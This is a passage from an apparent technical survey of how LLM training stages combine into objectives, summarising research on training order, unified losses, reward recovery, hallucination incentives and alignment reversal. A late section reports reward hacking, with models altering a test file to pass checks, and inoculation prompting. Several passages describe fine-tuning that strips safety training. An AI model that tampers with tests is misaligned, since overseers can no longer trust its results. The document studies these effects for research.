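Two models trained with the same losses on the same data can thus differ just because the stages ran in a different order. In the one-weight example, one order produces a model nearly optimal for A and the other a model nearly optimal for B. Besides the losses and data, predicting a model from its training therefore requires knowing the order and length of the stages, the reference model for each penalty, and any optimizer state that carries over.

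Whether this affects a short description of the model's behaviour depends on the size of the difference. Training strengthened the preference for helpful and for harmless replies in both of Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF models, so the same rough description fits both. A change of ten points in problem-solving accuracy is harder to leave out of a description. All of these experiments used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and none reordered the full pipeline of a deployed assistant, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

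Training order also leaves traces inside a model. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets in turn, each containing questions and answers about different people, with random strings in place of their names. They then gave the model new questions about those people and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The average activations for the six data sets fell along a line in the order of training. A linear classifier distinguished people in the first data set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the classifier's training data.

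Thirty more passes through all six data sets, mixed together, reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Without the mixed training, the classifier was about 85% accurate on an 8-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. After extra fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model could also state when it had learned about a person, with about 80% accuracy. These results concern when a model was last trained on particular facts, and they do not show that it uses this information in ordinary conversation.

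Training order also leaves a weaker trace in the weights. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) took pairs of models that had trained for one step each on the same two data sets, in opposite orders, and checked whether the difference between their weights pointed along the computed commutator or against it. This identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases across four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The test requires the original model, both data sets and both finished models. With only one of the finished models, it did no better than chance for three of the four original models.

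The order of the stages often had only a tiny effect on performance in these short runs. In one set of trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, held-out losses for the two orders differed by more than 0.0001 nats in only 28 of 90 cases. The difference along the commutator also shrank quickly with further training. When Sweeney trained pairs of 4-billion-parameter models on a third kind of text, the median pair kept 27% of the original difference after four updates and 7% after sixteen.

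## Proposals to write every stage as one objective

If one objective covered every stage, training could work on all of it at once instead of one part after another. Two papers propose partial versions. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives the gradients of SFT and RL from a common objective, the expected success rate plus a term for closeness to demonstrations. It concludes that developers can train both in one loss "without intrinsic conflict". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) turns unlabelled text into an RL task, in which the model reasons about a passage and the segment that follows serves as the correct answer. The optimum is then to give the most common continuation rather than to match how often each continuation occurs, as in the earlier "tea" example.

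### One loss on a changing mixture of data

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, make the most complete case for unity. They keep the next-token loss from start to finish and change only the data. At step t the loss is

L_t(π) = −Σ λ_{s,t}·E_{s,t}[log π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over the sources of data s, λ_{s,t} is the weight of a source at that step, and E_{s,t} is the average over its prompts and replies. The weights sum to 1.

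| Source | Prompts | Text to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | General corpus |
| Midtraining | None | Curated corpus |
| SFT | Instructions | Demonstrations |
| RL | Tasks with a checker | Correct replies from the current model, or from another fixed model |

RL fits this scheme because the gradient of the log-probability of success, log p, is the average next-token gradient over the model's correct replies. MaxRL is based on this identity. The system samples replies, gives the incorrect ones zero weight, and treats the correct ones as training text. If two of eight replies are correct, each of their tokens counts four times as much as a token of web text. A conventional pipeline is the special case in which one source at a time has all the weight.

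Some common methods fit the scheme less well. It can accommodate the different weights that REINFORCE and GRPO give to easy and hard prompts, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's clipping rule and KL penalty may not fit. Their table has no row for on-policy distillation, or for DPO, whose loss compares two replies. The scheme covers the first four of Olmo 3's six stages exactly and the RL stage approximately, but leaves out DPO.

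### Unified and staged training compared

Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists several people, their best friends and some clues, and the task is to work out which floor each person lives on. The RL puzzles combined types of clue in ways the worked solutions did not, for example by referring to the best friend of the person on the highest floor. In the staged runs, they trained the model on the solutions between pretraining and RL. In the unified runs, they did so during the last fifth of pretraining and again during RL.

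The best staged configuration solved 24.5% of puzzles with eight or nine people in a single attempt, and 73.5% within 16 attempts. With ten or eleven people, the figures were 16.9% and 64.8%. After the same number of RL updates, the best unified configurations had higher single-attempt accuracy on both sets of puzzles. They also did better on puzzles with twelve people, a size absent from training.

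The results at equal compute are mixed. Unified training was most accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was most accurate in between. The paper is inconsistent about coverage, the chance of success within 16 attempts. The main text reports higher coverage for staged training, while an appendix reports higher coverage for unified training at small and large budgets. On the twelve-person puzzles, unified training had better accuracy and coverage at almost every budget. Unified training also had more chances to produce a good result, because Song and colleagues tried five levels of mixing during pretraining and five during RL, but only six staged configurations.

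The largest difference was in how well the models still predicted general text. Loss on held-out general text was 2.537 nats per token after pretraining alone, and between 2.537 and 2.540 when pretraining included the puzzle solutions. Training on the solutions in a separate midtraining stage raised it to at least 4.135, and to 12.356 in the configuration that later solved the most puzzles. That is worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 10.8. But the midtraining stage contained only puzzles, whereas web pages make up more than a quarter of Olmo 3's midtraining data, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a model forgets in a typical staged pipeline.

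A second experiment used more realistic data. Song and colleagues pretrained and midtrained a 757-million-parameter model, then trained it with RL on mathematics while mixing in up to 5% of further midtraining text. The staged version was trained on the same text before RL.

| Measure | Staged | 5% mixed into RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of two benchmarks | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 53.0% | 65.1% |
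| HumanEval+ (coding) | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| HumanEval+ after further RL on coding | 22.9% | 25.0% |

The mixed model kept its general knowledge but was worse at coding than the other model. When both models then received the same further training, the mixed model learned coding better.

The gains seem to come mainly from the timing of the data rather than from the shared formula, and developers can change that timing without adopting a single loss. Song and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the midtraining and RL losses separately and added them with a fixed coefficient. On the same data, neither version consistently beat the other. InstructGPT already added a pretraining term to its RL objective in 2022.

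### Matching a target distribution

Huang and colleagues extend the idea behind their next-token loss identity, covered in the discussion of pretraining, to distillation and RL. They describe each algorithm by the distribution it moves the model towards and the divergence it reduces.

| Algorithm | Target | Divergence | Does the target depend on the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Training text | Forward KL | No |
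| SFT | Demonstrated replies | Forward KL | No |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | Teacher | Forward KL | No |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher | Reverse KL | No |
| MaxRL | The model's own correct replies | Forward KL | Yes |
| RL on average reward | The model's own correct replies | Forward KL, to a first approximation | Yes |

For the MaxRL row, let π⁺ be the current model π conditioned on a correct reply, and let p be the probability that π replies correctly. Every correct reply has π⁺(y) = π(y)/p, so the log ratio of π⁺ to π is always −log p, and KL(π⁺||π) = −log p. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, this divergence is 0.22 nats. Lowering it is the same as raising the log-probability of success.

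Two algorithms with the same target can produce very different models. Huang and colleagues distilled a mathematics teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training on the teacher's text raised the average score on three benchmarks from 15.3% to 47.5%, while on-policy distillation lowered it to 3.2%. With a teacher much closer to its student, on-policy distillation was slightly ahead, at 26.6% against 26.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise, which in on-policy distillation vanishes when student and teacher agree but can grow without limit when the student generates text to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

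When rewards are either 0 or 1, an ideal RL update keeps the relative probabilities of correct replies the same, as exact tilting does, so it would not change its own target. RL would then in effect have a fixed target, the filtered model.

Real updates disturb those proportions, and Huang and colleagues isolate one cause by giving every reply a reward of 1. The model then trains on whatever it samples, and the expected change in its weights is zero, but each update still moves them at random. Suppose a model gives replies A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so its entropy is 0.693. If a random update raises or lowers A's probability by 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.673. If the next update adds or subtracts another 0.1 with equal chance, the average entropy falls to 0.652. Neither reply becomes more likely on average, but the average entropy falls because entropy is concave, which means its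 value midway between two points is higher than the average of its values at those points.

The theorem requires entropy to be concave in the model's weights along every possible update. In a model with two replies and one adjustable logit, this holds only while the more likely reply has a probability below about 0.82. Beyond that point, the same noise would slightly raise the expected entropy, so the theorem explains only how a collapse begins here.

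In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy fell over time as the theorem predicts. It also trended downwards when every reply received a reward of −1, even though common replies then receive the most penalties, which might be expected to spread probability out. Entropy tended to rise in individual steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the rises. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, reduces the noise, and it slowed the loss of entropy in the RL runs. Noise therefore adds to the effect described earlier, in which common correct answers receive larger updates.

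As a remedy, Huang and colleagues penalize only changes in the proportions among correct replies. For one prompt the objective is

p − β·KL(π⁺||π0⁺),

where π0⁺ is the filtered model. Both terms are at their best when the model equals π0⁺, so the filtered model is the only optimum for every positive β. The ordinary KL penalty can only approach it by lowering β. In their runs on competition mathematics, the new penalty preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary one and allowed higher accuracy.

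### When one fixed function exists

Neither framework by itself provides a single objective in the first sense, one fixed function that every stage improves. Song and colleagues keep the same formula but change the data, and a loss depends on both. Every row of the table by Huang and colleagues describes lowering a divergence, but the target differs between rows.

A moving target does not rule out a fixed function, however. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, treats RL as a repeated pair of steps. The first weights the current model's replies by their reward and freezes the result as a target q. The second fits the model to q. For one prompt with 0/1 rewards,

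log p = Σ q(y)·log π(y) + H(q) + KL(q||π⁺).

When q is frozen, it equals π⁺, so the last term is zero. That term cannot become negative afterwards, and the entropy H(q) is constant during the second step, so any update that raises the first term raises log p by at least as much. Xu proves the corresponding result for the average reward over all prompts. If both steps are exact, RL never lowers this one function, although its target changes each time. Xu's practical algorithm uses samples and transformed rewards, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

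The argument extends to the mixtures of Song and colleagues if the weights λ stay constant. Define

F(π) = Σ λ_s·E_s[log π(y|x)] + λ_RL·E[log p(x)],

where the sum covers the fixed data sources. Those terms appear unchanged in the training loss, and the identity above takes care of the last one. Every update that lowers the loss on the frozen mixture therefore raises F by at least as much. F is a weighted sum of two familiar quantities, the log-likelihood of the data and the log-probability of success, and anyone who knows the data, the checker and the weights can write it down before training starts.

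The "tea" example shows what difference a schedule of stages makes. We can add a checker that accepts only "tea" and have F weight the text and the checker equally.

| Model | Probability of "tea" | Log-likelihood of text | Log success probability | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| After imitation | 0.70 | −0.61 | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| After a later RL stage | 0.99 | −1.39 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
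| Constant equal mixture | 0.85 | −0.68 | −0.16 | −0.42 |

In the staged version, F rises during imitation but ends the RL stage slightly below its starting value. The probability of "tea" is another function, and it rises in both stages. But if a third stage returns to imitation and brings that probability back to 0.70, no function can have risen at every stage, as in the earlier example of the two greetings. With constant weights, F is always a shared function for the same text and checker, so it is the schedule rather than reinforcement learning itself that removes the guarantee of a shared function.

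Two objectives can conflict even when a single function combines them. At the maximum of F, the model predicts the text less well than a model trained only to imitate it, and answers correctly less often than a model trained only with RL. The claim in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that SFT and RL have no intrinsic conflict is therefore too strong.

The runs by Song and colleagues only approximate this ideal. Their mixtures changed between pretraining and RL. Even a constant setting did not keep the weights exactly fixed, because the share of midtraining tokens shifted as the model's replies grew or shrank. In the larger experiment, the replies available for training came from versions of the model 12 to 44 updates old, so they were not quite the current model's successes.

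A model trained to the maximum of F would have a single objective in the first two senses, but not necessarily in the third (predictive description), because F, like the list of teachers in distillation, does not specify what the model should do with a prompt that fits several of its parts or none. Huang and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of their framework, whose main theorems concern behaviour on the training data and not generalization.

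### An objective that always fits

For the second sense (optimality), finding some objective is too easy. The reward constructed afterwards for the SFT target has a counterpart for any finished model π and any reference model π0 that gives nonzero probability to the same replies:

r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

The corresponding tilted distribution is π0·(π/π0) = π, so the finished model is exactly optimal for KL-regularized RL with this reward, for any β.

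The argument does not depend on how π was produced. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing part of the network with random numbers changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 1, rewards of −1.10, −0.41 and 1.79 make the damaged model optimal. The distribution-matching view has a similar problem, since every model perfectly matches at least one target, its own distribution.

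The statement that a model is optimal for some objective therefore excludes nothing. It becomes informative if the objective meets a further condition:

- The objective was known beforehand. The function F qualifies, and so does a reward model that developers fixed before the run.
- It is simple. If a bonus of 0.01 per word reproduced the log ratios of thousands of replies, one number would replace thousands.
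- It is predictive. A reward fitted on some prompts might give the right log ratios on others.

An objective can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a mathematics checker's 0/1 reward is simple and known beforehand, but it cannot be used to predict which of two correct methods the trained model will use more often.

### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains observed behaviour. One use in language modelling is to improve imitation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) extends the next-token loss with a term that links the model's scores at successive tokens, and extracts rewards from the demonstrations in the process. Other work tries to recover the reward behind a model already trained with RL, which bears more directly on whether a simple or predictive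 objective exists.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a known reward. They then fitted a new reward, a linear function of a model's internal representation of the text, to score the trained model's replies above the original's. The fitted rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. In a simpler test with single adjectives, the fitted reward separated toxic from non-toxic words fairly well, but its ranking correlated at only 0.40 with the true one.

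These figures overstate how much the method recovered. Joselowitz and colleagues chose non-toxic replies from the trained model and toxic ones from the original, so the data already had the distinction built in. The recovered rewards agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they were good toxicity classifiers but can't have been the same function as the training reward.

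*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) assumes less and needs only samples from the models before and after RL. For each prompt, it mixes one reply from the later model with several from the earlier one and trains a separate network to pick it out. The best possible score for this task is log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt, which is the reward from the triviality argument with β set to 1. A network must find regularities that hold across prompts to learn this score from samples, so the result can be predictive even though the formula is trivial.

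Beigi and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with known ones and found a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration. New models trained on the recovered rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the originals. They also split the recovered reward into features and looked for ones that were unusually active in replies that exploited the original reward, for example by being needlessly long. These features identified such replies with over 90% precision. These results are good evidence that a compact reward can describe what one stage of preference training changed.

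The recovered reward is weaker evidence about a whole pipeline, because it depends on which earlier model serves as the baseline. If two stages are exact tilts with rewards r1 and r2, comparing the final model with the output of the first stage gives r2/β2, while comparing it with the original model gives r1/β1 + r2/β2. If SFT came between the two models being compared, the recovered reward also includes whatever the demonstrations changed.

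Both groups also acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. These rewards can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt and in scale, since doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal model the same. Beigi and colleagues respond that they only need a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one from training. But for replies that neither model produces in the samples, the recovered score depends on how the network happens to generalize.

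Reading log ratios as rewards can also be misleading when training had no KL penalty. In the earlier example of drift, a checker accepted methods A and B equally. Training moved the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.78, B from 0.3 to 0.21, and the wrong answer C from 0.2 to 0.01, which gives log ratios of 0.44, −0.36 and −3.00. Someone who read these as rewards would conclude that training had penalized method B, although the checker accepted it every time.

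## Traces of each stage in finished models

A reward recovered from two checkpoints describes how one model differs from the other, but most people outside a laboratory have only the finished model. They have to infer each stage's influence from what the model does. The traces discussed earlier are the narrower range of solutions that pass@k measures and the record of training order in a model's activations. Others appear in ordinary answers. A behaviour is good evidence that a particular loss still matters if that loss predicts it and other plausible objectives do not, though few known cases fully meet this standard.

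### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the next-token loss to predict how language models would perform on tasks that look nothing like predicting text. A model trained on this loss learns which texts are common, so it should be more accurate when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task that only requires following a fixed rule. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven such tasks, including one with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet.

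| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common case | Accuracy, unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer as text | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | How common the variant of the game is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift cipher | Probability of the input as text | 21% | 11% |

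*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the argument as a use of Bayes' rule. The probability of a decoded sentence is proportional to how common the sentence is, multiplied by how well it fits the cipher. If the model decoded the cipher perfectly, only the right sentence would fit, and its frequency would not matter. But if the fit favours the right sentence over a wrong one by only 20 to 1, and the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, the model assigns the wrong sentence five times the probability of the right one.

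In a typical error, GPT-4 decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 12 places as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12.

Better performance on common ciphers than on rare ones is only weak evidence for the next-token loss. Practice helps under almost any kind of training, so a model rewarded only for correct decoding would also do best on the ciphers it was trained on most often. Practice is a less convincing explanation when the task stays the same and only the probability of the answer changes. Even then, the effect shows the influence of the training text more clearly than that of the loss formula. A model rewarded for always naming the most common next word,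 as in the "tea" example, would favour common sentences at least as strongly as one trained with a logarithmic loss.

McCoy and colleagues left the effects of instruction tuning for later work because they conjectured that the much longer pretraining phase does more to shape a model. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, for which that conjecture was less likely to hold because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The odds of a correct response were about 13 times higher for the most likely answers than for the least likely, compared with about 7 times higher for GPT-4. So o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but its dependence on the probability of the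 answer does not appear to have been weaker.

The effect of task frequency shrank with o1, which scored about the same on common and rare variants of each task in the original tests. When forming acronyms, it was right 100% of the time with the first letter of each word and 99.9% with the second letter, although it used far more reasoning tokens for the second. A difference in accuracy returned on harder tests. When sorting words that all began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

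These results show that o1 is not optimal for correctness on such tasks, because if it were, the probability of the answer as text would make no difference. Optimizing a weighted sum of text likelihood and success, like the function F in the previous section, could produce this pattern, and so could reinforcement learning on success alone that stopped before reaching the maximum. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every type of optimization a system has gone through. They could not tell whether the bias arose as o1 wrote its reasoning or as it chose between possible lines of reasoning.

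Later evidence is scattered. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It decoded the second word correctly as "zlmqwe" but turned the first into "ranker", a real word, instead of "rakibo". In another example, GPT-4o wrote out the mapping for every letter and decoded the text correctly. *CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it tested often got names wrong when decrypting text in two of its ciphers. This fits the prediction, because names are hard to guess from context, but *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning.

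*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of writing better instructions for models, including some reasoning models. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet. If so, part of the difficulty with rare ciphers comes from an unfamiliar procedure rather than a preference for likely text.

Apparently nobody has repeated the full set of tasks on the leading reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Models that can write and run a decoding program might get every answer right even if their text predictions are still biased. The number of tokens they use for likely and unlikely answers would then be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

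### Guessing when unsure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token training and right-or-wrong grading treat uncertainty differently. The next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so overconfidence raises the loss.

Kalai and colleagues give a general version of the argument. They take all the texts that the model gives a probability above some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the model's total probability for these texts minus their true frequency. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. Training that can make such changes should therefore leave the model calibrated, at least at that threshold.

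A model with calibrated probabilities can still state falsehoods. If a base model gives a date a 0.3 probability of being someone's birthday, it writes that date in about three of ten samples, in the same tone it uses for a well-known fact. It writes "I don't know" only as often as that phrase appears in similar training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

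Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing for a different reason. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t),

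which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Expected score with no penalty | With a 1-point penalty (t = 0.5) | With a 9-point penalty (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Answer "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checkers in reinforcement learning often grade the same way. If one of eight replies is a lucky guess and the other seven are wrong or admit ignorance, GRPO gives the guess a coefficient of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The update discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false answer. Benchmarks also add pressure, less directly, because developers use them to choose between checkpoints and recipes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

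Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But they also cite studies in which preference training reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Later stages can therefore improve a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable.

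*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests a larger set of models with factual questions on more than 40 topics. At its launch in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know.

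The rates differ widely among leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. On Artificial Analysis' revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

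A low rate does not mean a model knows more, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. On the earlier version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The revised benchmark also gives a net score that subtracts credit for wrong answers but not for refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the page, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank above Gemini under right-or-wrong grading but ranks below it when each error loses a point.

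The fall from 92% to 51% suggests that guessing can change a great deal without a comparable change in knowledge. The figures do not show which stage caused the fall, because the models differ in pretraining data, demonstrations, rewards and amount of reasoning. A developer could lower the rate of guessing by penalizing wrong answers in reinforcement learning, or by adding demonstrations with the answer "I don't know".

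One could also easily fit a single objective to each model afterwards, by saying that a model with a high rate maximizes its expected score with a low threshold t and that a more cautious model does so with a higher one. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues suggests a better test. Researchers could state different thresholds in the prompt and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. If it does, a short description would predict the model's behaviour under thresholds that weren't used to fit that description.

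### Reverting after further fine-tuning

A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's training as an assistant. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare this to a stretched spring. They attribute it to "elasticity", their term for a model's tendency to keep the distribution it learned from a very large pretraining set and lose what it later learned from a much smaller one.

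In one experiment, researchers divided an SFT data set into thirds and saved a checkpoint after training on each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. For Llama2-7B and a data set of general instructions, the training loss was 0.202 when the first checkpoint learned from the second's answers, and 0.159 when the second learned from the first's. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three data sets, though the smallest difference was 0.0002.

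Ji and colleagues conclude that returning towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. However, the two directions use different text, and the loss includes the entropy of that text. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, the loss would be lower going back even if the two distributions were equally hard to reach.

In a second experiment, which measured behaviour, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more examples in the first stage initially scored better, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at the start and then levelled off. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in TinyLlama versions pretrained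 on more text, within a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

A theorem supports the spring comparison. It states that adding a small third data set to the mixture changes the model's fit to each earlier set at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. Olmo 3's pretraining set was about 120 times as large as its SFT set, so new data would change the model's fit to the SFT set about 120 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set, up to constant factors.

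The theorem assumes that one model compresses all the data sets together. If that were accurate, the finished model would have a single objective in the second sense (optimality), namely the likelihood of all its training text combined. But pipelines usually train on the sets one after another and drop the earlier loss. In experiments by Song and colleagues, a model first trained on general text became much worse at predicting it after a separate stage on puzzle solutions, even though there was about 40 times as much general text. A model that fitted the combined data would hardly have changed its predictions for the general text. Ji and colleagues list the assumed shape of the data distribution as a limitation, and say that they could not afford to test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

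Others have adopted the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to individual examples, and argues that those the aligned model predicts worst do the most to pull it back. A more serious challenge comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, who derive a similar rebound from the current model alone. In the simplest version of their formula, the push on the probability of an aligned reply is proportional to

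−a·Σ q₊(i)² + (1 − a)·Σ q₋(i)²,

plus a separate term for the new training data. Here a is the probability of an aligned reply, and q₊ and q₋ are the distributions of the next token within aligned and non-aligned replies.

Suppose a is 0.9 and non-aligned replies start with one of four tokens equally often. If aligned replies always start with the same token, the push is −0.9 + 0.1·0.25 = −0.875. If they also use four tokens equally often, the push is −0.20. Narrow training therefore produces a stronger tendency to reverse. The formula does not include the pretraining distribution.

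It also implies that a misaligned model should rebound. Huang and colleagues tested this on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, after brief instruction training. A model that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of fine-tuning on benign replies, and safe models likewise became unsafe quickly. The harmful model's change is compatible with a return to the base model, which was not strongly misaligned either. But in another test, models trained on replies from a fixed template lost their safe behaviour faster than models trained on varied replies, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. Data set size alone does not explain this difference.

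In a third set of experiments, Huang and colleagues found a trace of the intermediate stage. They trained models towards one behaviour, reversed it, and chose checkpoints whose scores were close to the original baseline. When they trained these models on the first behaviour again, those that had originally trained on it for longer learned it faster. Two models could therefore behave alike on the test and still respond differently to the same new data. Neither the pull of pretraining alone nor the models' current behaviour accounts for this difference. The experiments cover only SFT with limited data, and they test the formula's qualitative predictions without measuring its terms directly.

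### The same check under a different prompt

In reinforcement learning, changing the prompt can change what a model does later even if the checker stays the same. Some of the clearest examples involve reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies this with arithmetic problems in which a model has to write an expression in one file but can also alter a second file that contains the test.

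In one condition, the training prompts included the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then exploited the loophole almost 100% of the time. Hacking almost disappeared when the sentence was removed after training, so the models had learned a behaviour that depended on the prompt.

This method is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested it with SFT on coding solutions that cheat, using prompts that asked for the cheating during training but not during testing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it did better than before training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Four instructions unrelated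 to cheating worked much less well, so the meaning of the added text mattered.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the effect as a change in which prompts the model associates with a behaviour. The size of the updates may also contribute. If a model gives a cheating solution a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, the loss on that solution is 3.0. If a request to cheat raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22, and training on the solution changes the model much less. Updates can also shrink in GRPO, which stops learning from a prompt once all the replies to it exploit the loophole and earn the same reward.

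The checker's rule does not determine how the model will behave without the added sentence. If every training prompt includes that sentence, a model that always alters the test earns the same reward as one that alters it only when the sentence is present. Which behavior the model learns depends on the associations the network already has. Strictly speaking, changing the prompts changes the objective, but someone who knew only the reward function would not see the difference.

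In *Countdown-Code*, the description "it exploits the loophole when the prompt suggests it" fits the results both with and without the hint. A model that tried to pass the test by any available means would have kept altering the file after the hint disappeared. The evidence comes from two models and one kind of task, and the experiment measured only this form of hacking, so the description may not predict whether the same training made the models more willing to deceive a user or sabotage other work.

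## From training losses to claims about a model's goals

A model that learned to alter a test file might also deceive its users, depending on what it learned to pursue. People often infer a language model's goal from its training loss. They conclude that the goal is prediction, because pretraining scores the model's predictions, or reward, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

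### The inference from loss to goal

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums because addition has the properties a fair bill needs, such as a total that does not depend on the order of the items. One register may work in decimal and another in binary, but the computational explanation is the same for both.

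People often take a shortcut to a computational-level description of a language model by reasoning that because developers trained it on loss L, its goal is L. Saying that a system has a goal means predicting that it will change its actions when different ones start to lead to the same outcome. The claim that the model's goal is L therefore concerns a single objective in the third sense (predictive description), and researchers can test it in new situations.

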